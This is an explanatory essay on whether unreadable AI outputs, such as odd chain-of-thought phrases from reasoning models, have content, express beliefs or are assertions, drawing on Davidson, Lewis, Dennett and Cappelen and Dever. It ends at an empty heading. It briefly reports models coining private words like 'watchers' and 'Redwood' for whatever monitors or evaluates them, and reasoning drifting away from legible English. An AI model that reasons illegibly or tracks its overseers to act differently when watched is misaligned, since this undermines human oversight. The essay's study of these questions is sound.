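# Whether AI outputs that cannot be interpreted count as assertions, beliefs or content

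## What an uninterpretable output is, and the three questions about it

AI systems sometimes produce output that readers cannot make sense of. The best-known examples come from reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage of working that METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The passage includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", broken up by stray quotation marks, and then continues with "Now final code steps".

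An output is *uninterpretable* when its readers cannot assign a meaning to it with the methods they have. The term is therefore relative, and any use of it has to name the readers and the methods. GPT-5's output "Ear illusions" is uninterpretable to an English speaker who has only the text, but someone with access to the model's internal states might be able to interpret it. The output might represent something that readers fail to recover, or it might represent nothing.

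### How a model comes to write such text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop requires the drawn token to make sense.

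The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, has an appendix on cases where randomly drawing the next token goes wrong. In one case, the model was working through a puzzle about brackets when the Chinese character for "falcon" appeared between "Then outer parentheses" and "might not be needed". At such points, the three most likely tokens typically still had about 70% of the probability between them, and the most likely one was a perfectly good continuation (often just "the"). The rest of the probability was spread over many very improbable tokens, and occasionally the software drew one of them. When the developers had the software discard extremely improbable tokens before drawing, the share of responses flagged for gibberish in their worst test version fell from 19.9% to 0.1%. The stray character is a very strong candidate for *noise*, meaning output that represents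 nothing, whatever caused it.

"Ear illusions" doesn't look like a slip of this sort. Both words are common, and "illusions" turns up in odd places across several OpenAI models, which suggests a habit learned in training.

The text a model writes before its final answer is its *chain of thought*. In its safety documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI describes training its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, after which they can produce a long chain of thought before responding. In the simplest version of this training, the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check scores the final answers, and the training procedure makes whatever the model wrote in its successful attempts more probable. Write $x$ for the problem, $z$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the correct answer. The quantity that training pushes up is then the probability of the correct answer:

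$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum covers every possible chain of thought. Each one's contribution depends only on how likely the model is to write it and how likely the right answer is to follow, not on whether a person could read it. So the text is under some indirect pressure not to get in the way of the answer, but under no direct pressure to remain English.

Sullivan and Koller turn this observation into a theorem. They measure a model's drift from human language by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows without limit as the model's probability of writing what people would write goes to zero. Their construction mixes any starting model with a second model that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. As the second model's share grows, the reward never falls below its starting level,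 and the drift goes to infinity. By contrast, training a model to imitate fixed example texts, including their chains of thought, keeps the drift below a finite limit.

The theorem shows that reinforcement learning permits drift, but not that drift will happen, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. Their experiments had mixed results. They trained three small models on school-level math problems, then asked other models to guess each answer from part of the chain of thought, without seeing the problem. For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning left the chains harder to follow than imitation training did. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. None of the three wrote anything as strange as the GPT-5 passage.

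A model can also come to repeat a strange word that it first produced by accident. The developers of ZAYA1-8B found that gibberish tokens are likely to reinforce themselves, because some of the attempts that earn reward happen to contain them. The repetition of a strange word therefore doesn't show that it has a meaning. It remains in dispute whether the most capable models' strange text is useful shorthand, aimless drift, accident or some mixture.

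According to *State over Tokens* (2025), the reasoning tokens in a chain of thought are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, and people can sometimes read them as steps toward it, but they don't faithfully explain the computation behind it. *Legibility*, or how easily a given reader can follow a text, is therefore different from accuracy about how the model reached its answer.

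### The kinds of case

Garbled text like "Ear illusions" is the easiest kind to notice, and ordinary words used in a private sense are much harder. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, tracks the vocabulary of OpenAI's o3 model through part of its training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or scoring the model from outside the scenario in its prompt. Spotting these terms took extensive manual review, whereas words like "disclaim" and "illusions" in degenerate reasoning stand out at once. A private use is arguably more misleading than gibberish, which a reader can at least tell is wrong, because a reader of "watchers" assigns it a meaning without hesitation and may assign the wrong one.

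Some outputs are partly interpretable. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (METR, 2025) quotes a passage of model output about whether to reuse known solutions to programming problems, some of which might fail because of "banned crates or code illusions". (Crates are Rust software packages.) "Code illusions" is not a standard English phrase, but the surrounding words narrow its meaning to something like code that looks valid but isn't.

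A code can look like garbage and still carry a complete message for a reader who has the key. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text into a form that people cannot read but language models can still use with little loss. Training a model on lists of numbers that another model wrote can change how the trained model behaves, even when no one can find anything in the numbers that explains the change. Whether these numbers have content is an open question, because something can change behavior without representing anything, as alcohol does.

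Other outputs are barely verbal or not verbal at all. A credit-scoring system may return a flag, a number or a label, and everyone can know how to act on it while still disputing what it represents. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, observe that the system's builders need its output to mean that the client is high-risk or low-risk, since that is the question they want answered. Cappelen and Dever deny that this need settles what the output means. Even if the system prints "Lucie is high risk", showing that the output means that Lucie is high risk takes a further, controversial argument.

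Text that is readable but too hard for anyone to follow is a different problem. A correct proof might run to fifty thousand pages of standard mathematical prose. A trained reader could explain any given line, but no one would grasp the whole. Nobody doubts that such a proof has content. The difficulty is in following and verifying it, and more time, more readers or a computer proof checker would help. The clipped jargon of some coding assistants is a milder case, irritating to read but still interpretable. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in plain English is "Only owners can merge".

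### How strong a claim "cannot be interpreted" is

The weakest version of the claim is that this reader cannot interpret the output now. The falcon character is opaque to someone who knows no Chinese, and o3's use of "watchers" was opaque to its developers until they had gone through enough transcripts. The reader may also be another model, and a close relationship to the writer doesn't guarantee success. Sullivan and Koller had models read chains of thought from siblings that had the same starting point, the same data and the same training method, with only the random seed changed. Among the Llama and Gemma models, siblings trained by reinforcement learning followed one another less well than siblings trained by imitation. (With Qwen it was the other way round.)

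A stronger claim is that nobody can interpret the output with any present tool. Scholars cannot read Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, for example, but hardly anyone concludes that the scribes were writing nothing. "Ear illusions" may be another example, but to be confident of that, one would need to know that researchers with access to the model had tried their best tools on it. Claims this strong also go out of date whenever the tools improve.

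The strongest claim is that no one could interpret the output even in principle. This could be true because the output is noise and has no content, or because it has *alien content*, which humans do not or cannot express. Cappelen and Dever defend the possibility of alien content. Failed attempts at interpretation cannot establish the strongest claim, however many there are, because there may be a method of interpretation that no one has found yet. Establishing it requires an argument about what content is. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about this claim, since nearly everyone accepts that an output can have content that a particular reader misses.

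### Content, belief and assertion

*Content* is what a sentence, signal or mental state represents, typically the conditions under which it would be true or accurate. For example, "The bridge is icy" is true if the bridge is icy. A *belief* is a state that represents something as true and guides what its holder does and infers. A driver who believes that the bridge is icy slows down. *Assertion* is the act of presenting something as true, and others can hold the speaker to account for it. If the driver tells a passenger that the bridge is icy and it turns out to be dry, the passenger can reasonably complain.

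These definitions raise three questions about an uninterpretable output: whether it has content, whether it expresses a belief, and whether producing it is an assertion. The answers can differ. For example, an actor who says the line about the bridge on stage utters something with content but doesn't believe or assert it. The silent driver believes it but asserts nothing, while a liar asserts it without believing it.

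Belief and assertion both need content, because one has to believe or assert something. An output with no content therefore asserts nothing, but whoever produced it may still have beliefs. Someone who believes that the house is on fire may only manage to scream. The scream is good evidence of the belief, but it doesn't state that the house is on fire. Similarly, garbled text from a model shows at most that this text doesn't put the model's beliefs into words, and leaves open whether the model has any.

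The credit-scoring flag shows that the three questions can have different answers for the same AI output. The flag plausibly has content, but few people would say the scoring system has a belief about Lucie, and if anyone asserts that Lucie is high risk, it is probably the bank that acts on the flag. Cappelen and Dever hold a similar view of current AI systems in general, which they think have nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs. They add that alien contents may have no role in any practice of assertion.

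Whether the flag has content is a question for *metasemantics*, the theory of what makes an expression or state mean what it does. A metasemantic theory explains why "bridge" has the meaning a dictionary records. Candidate explanations include the intentions of speakers, the conventions of a community, causal links to the world, and the interpretation that makes best sense of the speaker as a whole. People rarely need to choose among these when they talk to one another, because the candidates mostly agree, but they can disagree about AI outputs.

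What a sentence means can differ from what a speaker means by it. A dinner guest who remarks that it is getting late may mean that it is time to go home. English determines what the sentence means, and the guest's intention determines what else he means by it. METR noticed a similar case in GPT-5's reasoning, where the model seemed to use "Redwood", the name of a real AI safety organization, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. If the model wrote "Redwood is running this test" while METR was running it, the sentence would be false in ordinary English but true if "Redwood" is read the way the model uses it, as roughly "some safety evaluator". To judge whether the model was mistaken, an evaluator has to decide which meaning counts.

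It is also unclear whether a model has the intentions that speaker meaning requires. If it has none, the remaining possible sources of meaning are the pattern of the output's use and *derived meaning*, which an output inherits from the human texts or conventions behind it. The falcon character is a test case for derived meaning. It has a meaning in Chinese, but on any plausible account nobody meant anything by it when it appeared among the brackets.

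The main positions answer the three questions as follows, for an output that no present reader can interpret.

| Position | Has it content? | Does it express a belief? | Is it an assertion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretivism: to have meanings or beliefs is to be interpretable as having them | No, if interpretation is impossible even in principle | No, on the same condition | No, on the same condition |
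| Alien content: outputs can mean what humans cannot express | Possibly | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Speakers' intentions fix meaning | Only if the system has the right intentions | Only if the system has beliefs | Only if the system intends to put something forward as true |
| A shared language fixes meaning | Yes, where the words keep their public use | A separate matter | Only if the community treats it as one |
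| A belief is whatever state plays the role of a belief | Left open for the output | Possibly, if such a state lies behind it | Left open |
| To assert is to take on responsibility for a claim | Needed for assertion | Not needed, since liars assert | No, unless someone can answer for a definite claim |

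## The view that nothing uninterpretable has content

Interpretivists think that a sentence's meaning depends on how it can be interpreted. For example, a sentence means that it is raining because that reading belongs to the best overall account of what its speaker says, believes, wants and does. On this view, an AI output represents nothing if no reading of it belongs to any such account.

The argument for this view starts from how people learn meanings. A child learns "rain" from people who use the word in front of her, and her only evidence is what they do and what is happening around them. If two hypotheses about what a speaker means agree on everything he has done and everything he would do in any circumstances, it is hard to see what could make one right and the other wrong. If the right meaning were hidden in the speaker's mind, nobody could have learned it from anyone else. The philosopher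 W. V. Quine concluded that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what observable behavior can reveal, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains.

### How an interpreter gets started

Quine's student Donald Davidson developed this idea in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Radical interpretation means working out a creature's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson's interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary or information about what the speaker thinks.

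The interpreter can observe that the speaker holds a certain sentence true on a certain occasion. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, point out that one can know this much without knowing which truth the speaker takes the sentence to state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a German example. The interpreter observes that:

- the speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.

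From this the interpreter conjectures that:

- "Es regnet" is true in the speaker's language if and only if it is raining.

The observation is about the speaker's attitude, while the conjecture is about meaning, because Davidson thinks that to understand a sentence is to know the conditions under which it would be true. Inferring the conjecture from the observation requires an assumption, since people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. A man who says "Es regnet" in a downpour might mean that it is raining and believe it, or he might mean that the sun is shining and be mistaken about the weather. Davidson argues in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together.

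The *principle of charity* makes this possible: the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and coherent. The philosopher Piers Rawling states it as a requirement to interpret people as largely rational and largely right, at least about their immediate surroundings. With the beliefs roughly fixed, the interpreter can work out what the speaker's words mean, then go back and attribute some errors where this makes better sense of the speaker.

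Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) presents charity as a precondition of finding anyone mistaken. Someone who thinks that whales are fish must also believe enough true things about whales, such as that they are huge and live in the sea, for his mistake to be about whales at all. If an interpreter took nearly all of a speaker's beliefs to be false, nothing would be left to determine what those beliefs were about.

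Davidson also gives an everyday example in which a ketch sails past and a friend with good eyesight and a clear view says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands.) The friend may have misjudged the mast, but more plausibly he uses "yawl" a little differently. METR follows the same policy when it reads "Redwood" in GPT-5's reasoning as roughly "some safety evaluator".

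A single sentence is never enough for an interpreter to work out what it means. Snow is white and grass is green, so it is true that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. The interpreter can reject this as an account of the sentence's meaning only because "Schnee" also appears in other sentences, which the speaker uses where there is snow and no grass. For the same reason, an isolated string of text gives an interpreter very little evidence of what it means.

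### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's delivery cart writes the unknown word "vosk" to its log on some floors and slows down whenever it does. An interpreter compares three possible meanings with the cart's behavior on five floors.

| Floor | Does the cart write "vosk" and slow down? | Is the floor wet? | Is it slippery? | Is it shiny? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet tile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
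| Wet gravel | No | Yes | No | No |
| Freshly waxed tile | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dry carpet | No | No | No | No |
| Dry, rough tile under a bright lamp | Yes | No | No | Yes |

"Wet" matches the cart's use of the word on two floors, "slippery" on four and "shiny" on all five. An interpreter who counted only true beliefs would choose "shiny". But slowing down on a slippery floor makes immediate sense for anything that has to avoid skidding, while slowing down on a shiny floor makes sense only if the cart also takes shiny floors to be slippery.

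The interpreter can test this by letting the cart drive over the rough tile until its wheels register a good grip. If the cart then stops writing "vosk" there, though the tile is still shiny, "slippery" is the better reading. The earlier "vosk" was then an understandable mistake, since the tile looked waxed from a distance. If the cart keeps writing "vosk", "shiny" looks better again.

In a different version of the case, the cart writes "vosk" on about one floor in ten, with no relation to the floor, the traffic or anything else, and drives the same way whether or not it writes the word. All proposed meanings fit equally badly. An interpretivist concludes that the word has no meaning, and in this case that seems right.

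Suppose instead that the cart slows down after each "vosk" and so avoids collisions, but the places where it writes the word have nothing in common that the interpreter can put into English. This case is harder because the word clearly belongs to a successful pattern of behavior, but every candidate translation fails. Whether an interpretivist has to call the word noise depends on who counts as an interpreter.

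### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* argues against the idea that people might think in ways so different from ours that no translation is possible. Davidson associates a way of thinking with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into one another, so he asks whether we can make sense of a language we could not translate at all.

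A quick argument for this view is that any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity in our language is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson thinks this is true but finds it unsatisfactory to simply assert it, because that makes translatability the test of being a language by decree. He thinks it should be the conclusion of an argument.

Davidson's argument begins with the link between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honor bright must intentionally present himself as believing exactly that. It seems unlikely that we could attribute such specific attitudes to a speaker without being able to translate his words. Davidson admits that this is not a proof until someone explains the link in more detail.

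Davidson then considers a chain of languages. We can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian can't be translated into English. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and if they seemed to tell us that they were, we would wonder whether we had understood Saturnian properly. This reply is weaker than it looks, because if our translations from Saturnian had worked for decades in trade, engineering and medicine, we would have good reason to believe a Saturnian who told us that Plutonian was a language.

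In the main part of the argument, Davidson looks for another mark of a language that doesn't depend on translation. One candidate is that a language *organizes* the world or experience. But organizing a closet means arranging the shirts and shoes in it, and someone told to organize the closet itself without touching its contents would be bewildered. A language that organizes things has to pick out those things, and Davidson thinks this makes it very like our own. Another candidate is that a language *fits* experience. But for a set of sentences to fit all the possible evidence is for them to be true, so an alien language would be one whose sentences are "largely true but not translatable".

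Davidson denies that we understand truth well enough, apart from translation, to use this as a test. He relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth for a language $L$. For every sentence $s$ of $L$, the theory must entail a statement of the form

$$s \text{ is true in } L \text{ if and only if } p,$$

where $p$ is a translation of $s$ into the language in which we state the theory. Davidson thinks that nothing captures our grasp of truth better than this condition, which uses the notion of translation. So he sees little hope for a test of alien languages that separates the two. He concludes that we could never have good grounds for crediting anyone with a radically different set of concepts or beliefs.

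The argument depends mostly on the step about truth, which is also the most doubtful. Tarski's condition describes what we need in order to *state* when a foreign sentence is true. If we can't state a sentence's truth conditions, it doesn't follow that it has none. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* objects more broadly that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that his claims about interpretation don't support.

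Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't cover the familiar examples of unreadable AI text, because it concerns a language that we could not translate at all. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally, and thinks we can make sense of such a failure because the translation around it succeeds. GPT-5's "Ear illusions" is a local failure, since the text it occurs in is otherwise mostly English. The argument would apply more directly to a model that had drifted so far that none of its output was readable.

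### How Lewis and Dennett differ

David Lewis replied to Davidson in a paper with the same title, *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the position and charge of every particle in him, his whole history, and what he would do in other circumstances. The interpreter must work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers notes that Davidson's interpreter has only behavior to work with. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the project to AI systems.

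Lewis asks how the physical facts determine what Karl thinks, and he says that the all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatizing this question. He isn't asking how anyone could find out what Karl thinks.

Lewis also has the interpreter begin by explaining all of Karl's behavior, including his words, in terms of beliefs and desires that would give him good reasons for what he does. He keeps the principle of charity but makes allowances for a person's history. If Karl's evidence was misleading, the interpreter should attribute to him the errors that we would have made in his place. Lewis thinks Davidson pays too much attention to language as an expression of belief and too little to language as a social practice.

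The interpreter assigns meanings to Karl's sentences only after this, and Lewis's conditions for doing so are demanding. If Karl's word "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it unless a lion is present, believe that the people he talks to want the same, and come to believe that a lion is present when he hears one of them say it. The delivery cart meets none of the conditions that involve other speakers. Lewis could allow that some state of the cart represents slippery floors and still deny that "vosk" is a word for them.

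On this account, something counts as a system of beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to the constraints. More than one interpretation might conform, or none might. Lewis accepts that Karl might have no beliefs, desires or meanings at all.

Daniel Dennett focuses on predicting behavior rather than on language. Taking what he calls the *intentional stance* toward something means treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, someone playing against a chess program does better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by tracing its circuits. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argues that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense.

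So Dennett's test for whether a system has beliefs is successful prediction, where Davidson's is successful translation. By Dennett's test, a system can be interpretable as a whole even if some of its output is not. For example, an observer might reliably predict that a coding model will find and fix a bug, and explain this by what the model believes about the program, without assigning any meaning to the odd phrases in its reasoning.

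### Interpretable by whom?

The claim that content requires interpretability can mean two very different things:

- *The weak thesis*: an output has content only if some ideal interpreter, who knew all the facts about the system and its surroundings, could assign it a meaning.
- *The strong thesis*: an output has content only if we can assign it a meaning with the methods we have.

Suppose researchers have studied a model's strange text for months and cannot say what it means. The strong thesis implies that the text is noise. The weak thesis implies this only if an ideal interpreter would fail too. The researchers' failure is some evidence of that, but how strong it is depends on how good their methods are and how hard they tried. Often the best evidence that text is noise comes from knowing how it was produced. ZAYA1-8B's developers know what sort of accident puts the Chinese character for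 "falcon" among its brackets, so the character very probably represents nothing, whether or not they can read Chinese.

The strong thesis is very hard to believe. It implies that o3's use of "watchers" in a private sense had no content until OpenAI's staff worked out what it meant, and that a coded message has no content until someone finds the key. It also implies that content varies from reader to reader, so the same message would both have content and lack it.

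None of the three philosophers is committed to the strong thesis. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter fits the weak one, and so does Dennett's view, since a pattern can support predictions that nobody has yet made. Davidson is harder to place because he writes about translation into *our* language, which sounds like the strong thesis. But his interpreter can gather as much behavioral evidence as she likes and isn't limited to the methods available at a particular time.

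A defender who retreats to the weak thesis can rule out much less. If the ideal interpreter can have concepts that no human has, the weak thesis is compatible with alien content. It still excludes content that even an ideal interpreter could not discover from all the facts about a system's workings, behavior, history and surroundings. This is a substantial claim about what content is, but it gives no quick way to classify an unreadable output.

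### Objections and replies

Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may extend beyond anything we could conceive. He imagines people whose mental age never rises above nine, who manage everyday matters but will never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. One of them might wonder whether the world has features that none of them could ever grasp. We can see that it does, but an argument like Davidson's would imply that the thought makes no sense. Nagel sees no reason to assume that our own position is different.

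An interpretivist can reply that other adults can interpret an adult's talk about Maxwell's equations, which protects the weak thesis. A follower of Davidson might add that the nine-year-olds could translate most of what adults say about ordinary things, so their failure is only local. But the sentences about physics would still have content that the children could never state. People have sometimes expanded their language to take in new ideas, as they did with relativity, but Nagel's nine-year-olds cannot, and in some cases we may not be able to either. Nagel's objection therefore defeats the strong thesis and any version of Davidson's view that requires every contentful sentence to be translatable into our language.

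Cappelen and Dever raise two objections that they think hold even if we accept Davidson's general approach. One is that the method may fail to translate activity that is plainly intelligent. We might see that an alien is sorting objects into categories, guided by beliefs and desires, and find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. The cart that avoids collisions for no reason we can put into English is a simple example.

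The interpretivist has a fairly good answer. If an interpreter can learn which places lead the cart to write "vosk", she can adopt the word, as people adopt foreign words that have no English equivalent. She must also understand some of the cart's activity already, or she could not tell that it was intelligent. She knows, for example, that the word has to do with avoiding collisions. But knowing what a word is useful for is less than knowing what it means, and she may never learn to apply it. If success means translation by a human interpreter, Cappelen and Dever are right that the method can fail where there is content. This doesn't refute the weak thesis, because the ideal interpreter may have the category that the human lacks.

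Cappelen and Dever give more weight to their other objection, that radical interpretation may never get started on current AI systems. The method needs beliefs and desires, rational action, or knowledge to work on, and they doubt that these systems have them. Davidson's basic evidence is the sentences that a speaker holds true, which are hard to identify for a language model. Because the software draws tokens at random, a model can write a sentence on one run and its denial on the next. It also writes fiction and arguments for positions on request. A Davidsonian could not begin until someone explained which of these sentences, if any, the model holds true.

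One possible reply is to accept that a system without beliefs or goals has no content of its own, and to say that the credit-scoring flag means whatever the people who built it and rely on it use it to mean. Cappelen and Dever themselves suggest that something like radical translation might work for AI systems if it took account of how they serve human purposes. But if the model has no beliefs or goals, this reply may leave unreadable reasoning text such as "Ear illusions" without any content, because no person has given the phrase a use. That conclusion would depend mostly on the premise that the model lacks beliefs and goals, and very little on readers' failure to interpret the phrase.

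The other reply is to require less than full beliefs and desires. The cart has a state that responds to slippery floors and slows it down, and that may be enough for an interpreter to begin. But weaker requirements exclude fewer interpretations, so several rival readings are more likely to fit equally well.

### Denson and Fazi on language models

Shane Denson and M. Beatrice Fazi debated in 2025 whether Davidson's argument applies to language models. Fazi had argued a year earlier that a model has no access to the outside world and doesn't refer to it, but builds a "world within", a coherent whole made of the relations among its internal representations. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, objects that this inner world is the kind of separate conceptual scheme that Davidson showed to be unintelligible. When a model cites a book that doesn't exist, we notice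 the error only because we take most of its output to be about the same things we talk about. If the model's language concerned another world, we would have no grounds for calling any of it a mistake.

Denson's account also bears on the objection that AI systems may lack beliefs. Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, but Denson observes that we usually interpret a model's sentences without supposing that it believes anything. Their meaning may come partly from the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text, although Denson thinks training transforms that text too much to preserve any particular belief. Charity is then reduced to the assumption that the output as a whole broadly agrees with the world.

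Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that invented books are errors only from a human point of view. The model continues a text in a probable way whether the result is true or false. People and models share tokens, but it doesn't follow that they share meanings or a view of what exists. Fazi would rather speak of three worlds: the machine's, the human one, and one they share. Fazi also thinks that Davidson was wrong to equate interpreting a language with translating it, and that he misrepresented his opponents, since the historian of science Thomas Kuhn came to describe failures of translation between theories as local.

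Denson better explains why most model output is easy to use. If "sea" in a model's text had nothing to do with the sea, it would be a remarkable coincidence that people can plan voyages with its help. But a model can use most words in their ordinary senses and still depart from them in particular places, and Fazi's warning about shared tokens applies to those cases. In most of what GPT-5 writes, "illusions" is an ordinary English word. When it appears after "Ear", a reader therefore has reason to try the ordinary meaning first, but this doesn't show that the word still has that meaning, or any meaning, there.

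## The view that AI outputs can mean what humans cannot say

Cappelen and Dever imagine a region where people have begun to die younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining system everything they can find, from medical records and weather data to traffic logs, and it identifies one factor as crucial. The system classifies some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of this factor. The factor might be a known parasite, or a new disease that only needs a name. But Cappelen and Dever think it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so thoroughly that the researchers would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

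If there is such a factor, the system's output is correct when it picks out things that have the factor and incorrect when it doesn't, which is roughly what it means to have content. English has no word for the factor, but this seems to show only a limit of English. People coined words for things they could notice and that mattered to them, and these needn't include every pattern a machine can find in a mass of data.

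In this example, people at least know that the output sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, as the word "infected" does. They might therefore learn the category from instances or settle for a similar one. In Cappelen and Dever's other main example, people lack even this knowledge. An AI system draws maps and is free to redesign its own methods. It adopts projections that people find unnatural, represents distances in a non-Euclidean geometry, and combines spatial, temporal and political relations in one layout. Eventually nobody can read the maps, or even recognize them as maps.

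The map example is persuasive because the change is gradual. The early maps plainly represent the terrain, and it would be strange if a revision that made a map more accurate also removed its content. But accuracy needs a standard, such as whether a vehicle steering by the map reaches its destination. If nothing uses the maps, there is much less reason to think they still represent anything.

Output in ordinary English could have alien content too. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a sentence from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, might express a constraint on probabilities and have no truth conditions. The facts that give its sentences their meaning might also be unfamiliar, such as how Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied training text, extracts and stores pages.

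These are only possibilities, and the same two philosophers have since become more confident about ordinary cases. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. When it answers that Paris is the capital of France, they take its words to mean what they mean in English. A hidden meaning remains possible, but they think this matters only where it is no longer obvious what the system means. That is true of "Ear illusions" but not of most of what GPT-5 writes. (If ChatGPT has beliefs, their complaint that Davidson's method has nothing to work on no longer applies to it, though the book repeats the complaint.)

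*Going Whole Hog* also mentions possible evidence from inside a model. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe what activates the individual neurons, or basic computing units, of an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". The best description of another was truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of what a neuron did. Some of these neurons may track something humans have no concept for, but they may also respond to several ordinary things, and the poor descriptions may only show the limits of GPT-4. Cappelen and Dever agree that the results don't straightforwardly show alien content.

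### Bridging and integration

Translation pairs sentences that have the same content, so it cannot work if people lack the content altogether. Cappelen and Dever think people could still cope in two ways.

*Bridging* means finding a content of our own that is close enough to the output's. The logician Gottlob Frege thought it unlikely that two people attach exactly the same sense to a name, but similar senses are enough for them to communicate. The match can also be partial, as when a verbal description of a painting captures only some of what the painting depicts. In the data-mining example, health officials might treat the system's output as a warning of raised mortality. This interpretation would be useful, but it would leave out whatever connects the patients with the birds.

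Bridging is harder when the contents are of different kinds. On one view, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so it is neither true nor false, while "I am in pain" is a statement. Yet a listener who takes "ouch" as the statement will have no trouble, because the two have much the same function in conversation. So to find a bridge to an alien content, people would need to know what function that content has for the AI system.

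*Integration* means acquiring the alien content by adding a word for it to our language. Cappelen and Dever use the made-up word "gloobish" to separate two ways of doing this:

- With *semantic deference*, "gloobish" means "having whatever feature the system signals with its red light". The reference to the system is part of the meaning.
- With *metasemantic deference*, "gloobish" simply means that feature, whatever it is. The system explains how the word got its meaning but isn't part of the meaning.

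If the engineers had wired the light to flash for ducks, ducks would have been gloobish under semantic deference but not under metasemantic deference. Under metasemantic deference, the word stands for the feature that the system picks out as it was actually wired.

Semantic deference is easy but achieves very little. Anyone can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, but this doesn't help someone who knows no Greek understand those words. Metasemantic deference would bring the content itself into our language, but Cappelen and Dever aren't sure it is possible. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them as knowing more, and it may not make sense to respect an AI system in that way. Whether metasemantic deference is possible also depends on how the system's outputs get their meaning. If they get it through causal interaction, interacting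 with the system for a while may be enough. If they get it through conventions of trust and truthfulness, AI systems may be unable to take part.

The worry about respect doesn't seem serious. Astronomers named quasars from telescope recordings before they knew what quasars were, and they didn't need to respect the telescopes to do so. But they knew they were naming sources of radio waves in the sky, whereas people with an unreadable map might not even know what sort of thing they were trying to name. How far people can learn a machine's categories in practice is an empirical question.

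### The pet rock

If meaning can arise in unfamiliar ways, it isn't clear why a rock should lack it. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone, Alex, who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions, belongs to no chain of speakers who pass on a word, and gives an interpreter nothing to interpret. Alex replies that these are all *human* ways of having meaning. A rock's meaning, he says, depends on where its quartz crystals are, and a cluster on the upper left means that it's snowing.

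Cappelen and Dever answer by comparing content to a recession. Creatures without banks, jobs or money could still have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but their all needing haircuts could not be a recession, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity. Whatever makes something a recession must therefore have something to do with economic activity. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever gives an object its content must help to explain why the object is right in some circumstances and wrong in others. The position of the crystals does not help to explain this.

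This reply needs an agreed idea of what content is, and the more alien the supposed content, the less agreement there will be. Cappelen and Dever then turn to what contents are *for*. They suggest that a name such as "Aristotle" refers to the man at the start of a chain of uses, rather than to whoever best fits our description of him, because people use names to gather information about distant individuals whom they partly misdescribe. They call this sort of explanation, of why certain facts and not others fix what something means, *meta-metasemantics*.

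They apply the idea to an imaginary AI system that guides the world economy. Someone proposes that the contents of its outputs are probability distributions over strategies in certain games. People judge the system by how well it guides the economy and spots opportunities to do so. If these contents make the best sense of that assessment, there is a reason to accept them, even though nobody would recognize them as contents at first sight. So a defender of alien content needs to say what the content does for the system or for those who rely on it. It is not enough to point out that a text is strange and that humans may lack the concepts for it, because Alex could say the same about his rock.

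### Eklund's questions

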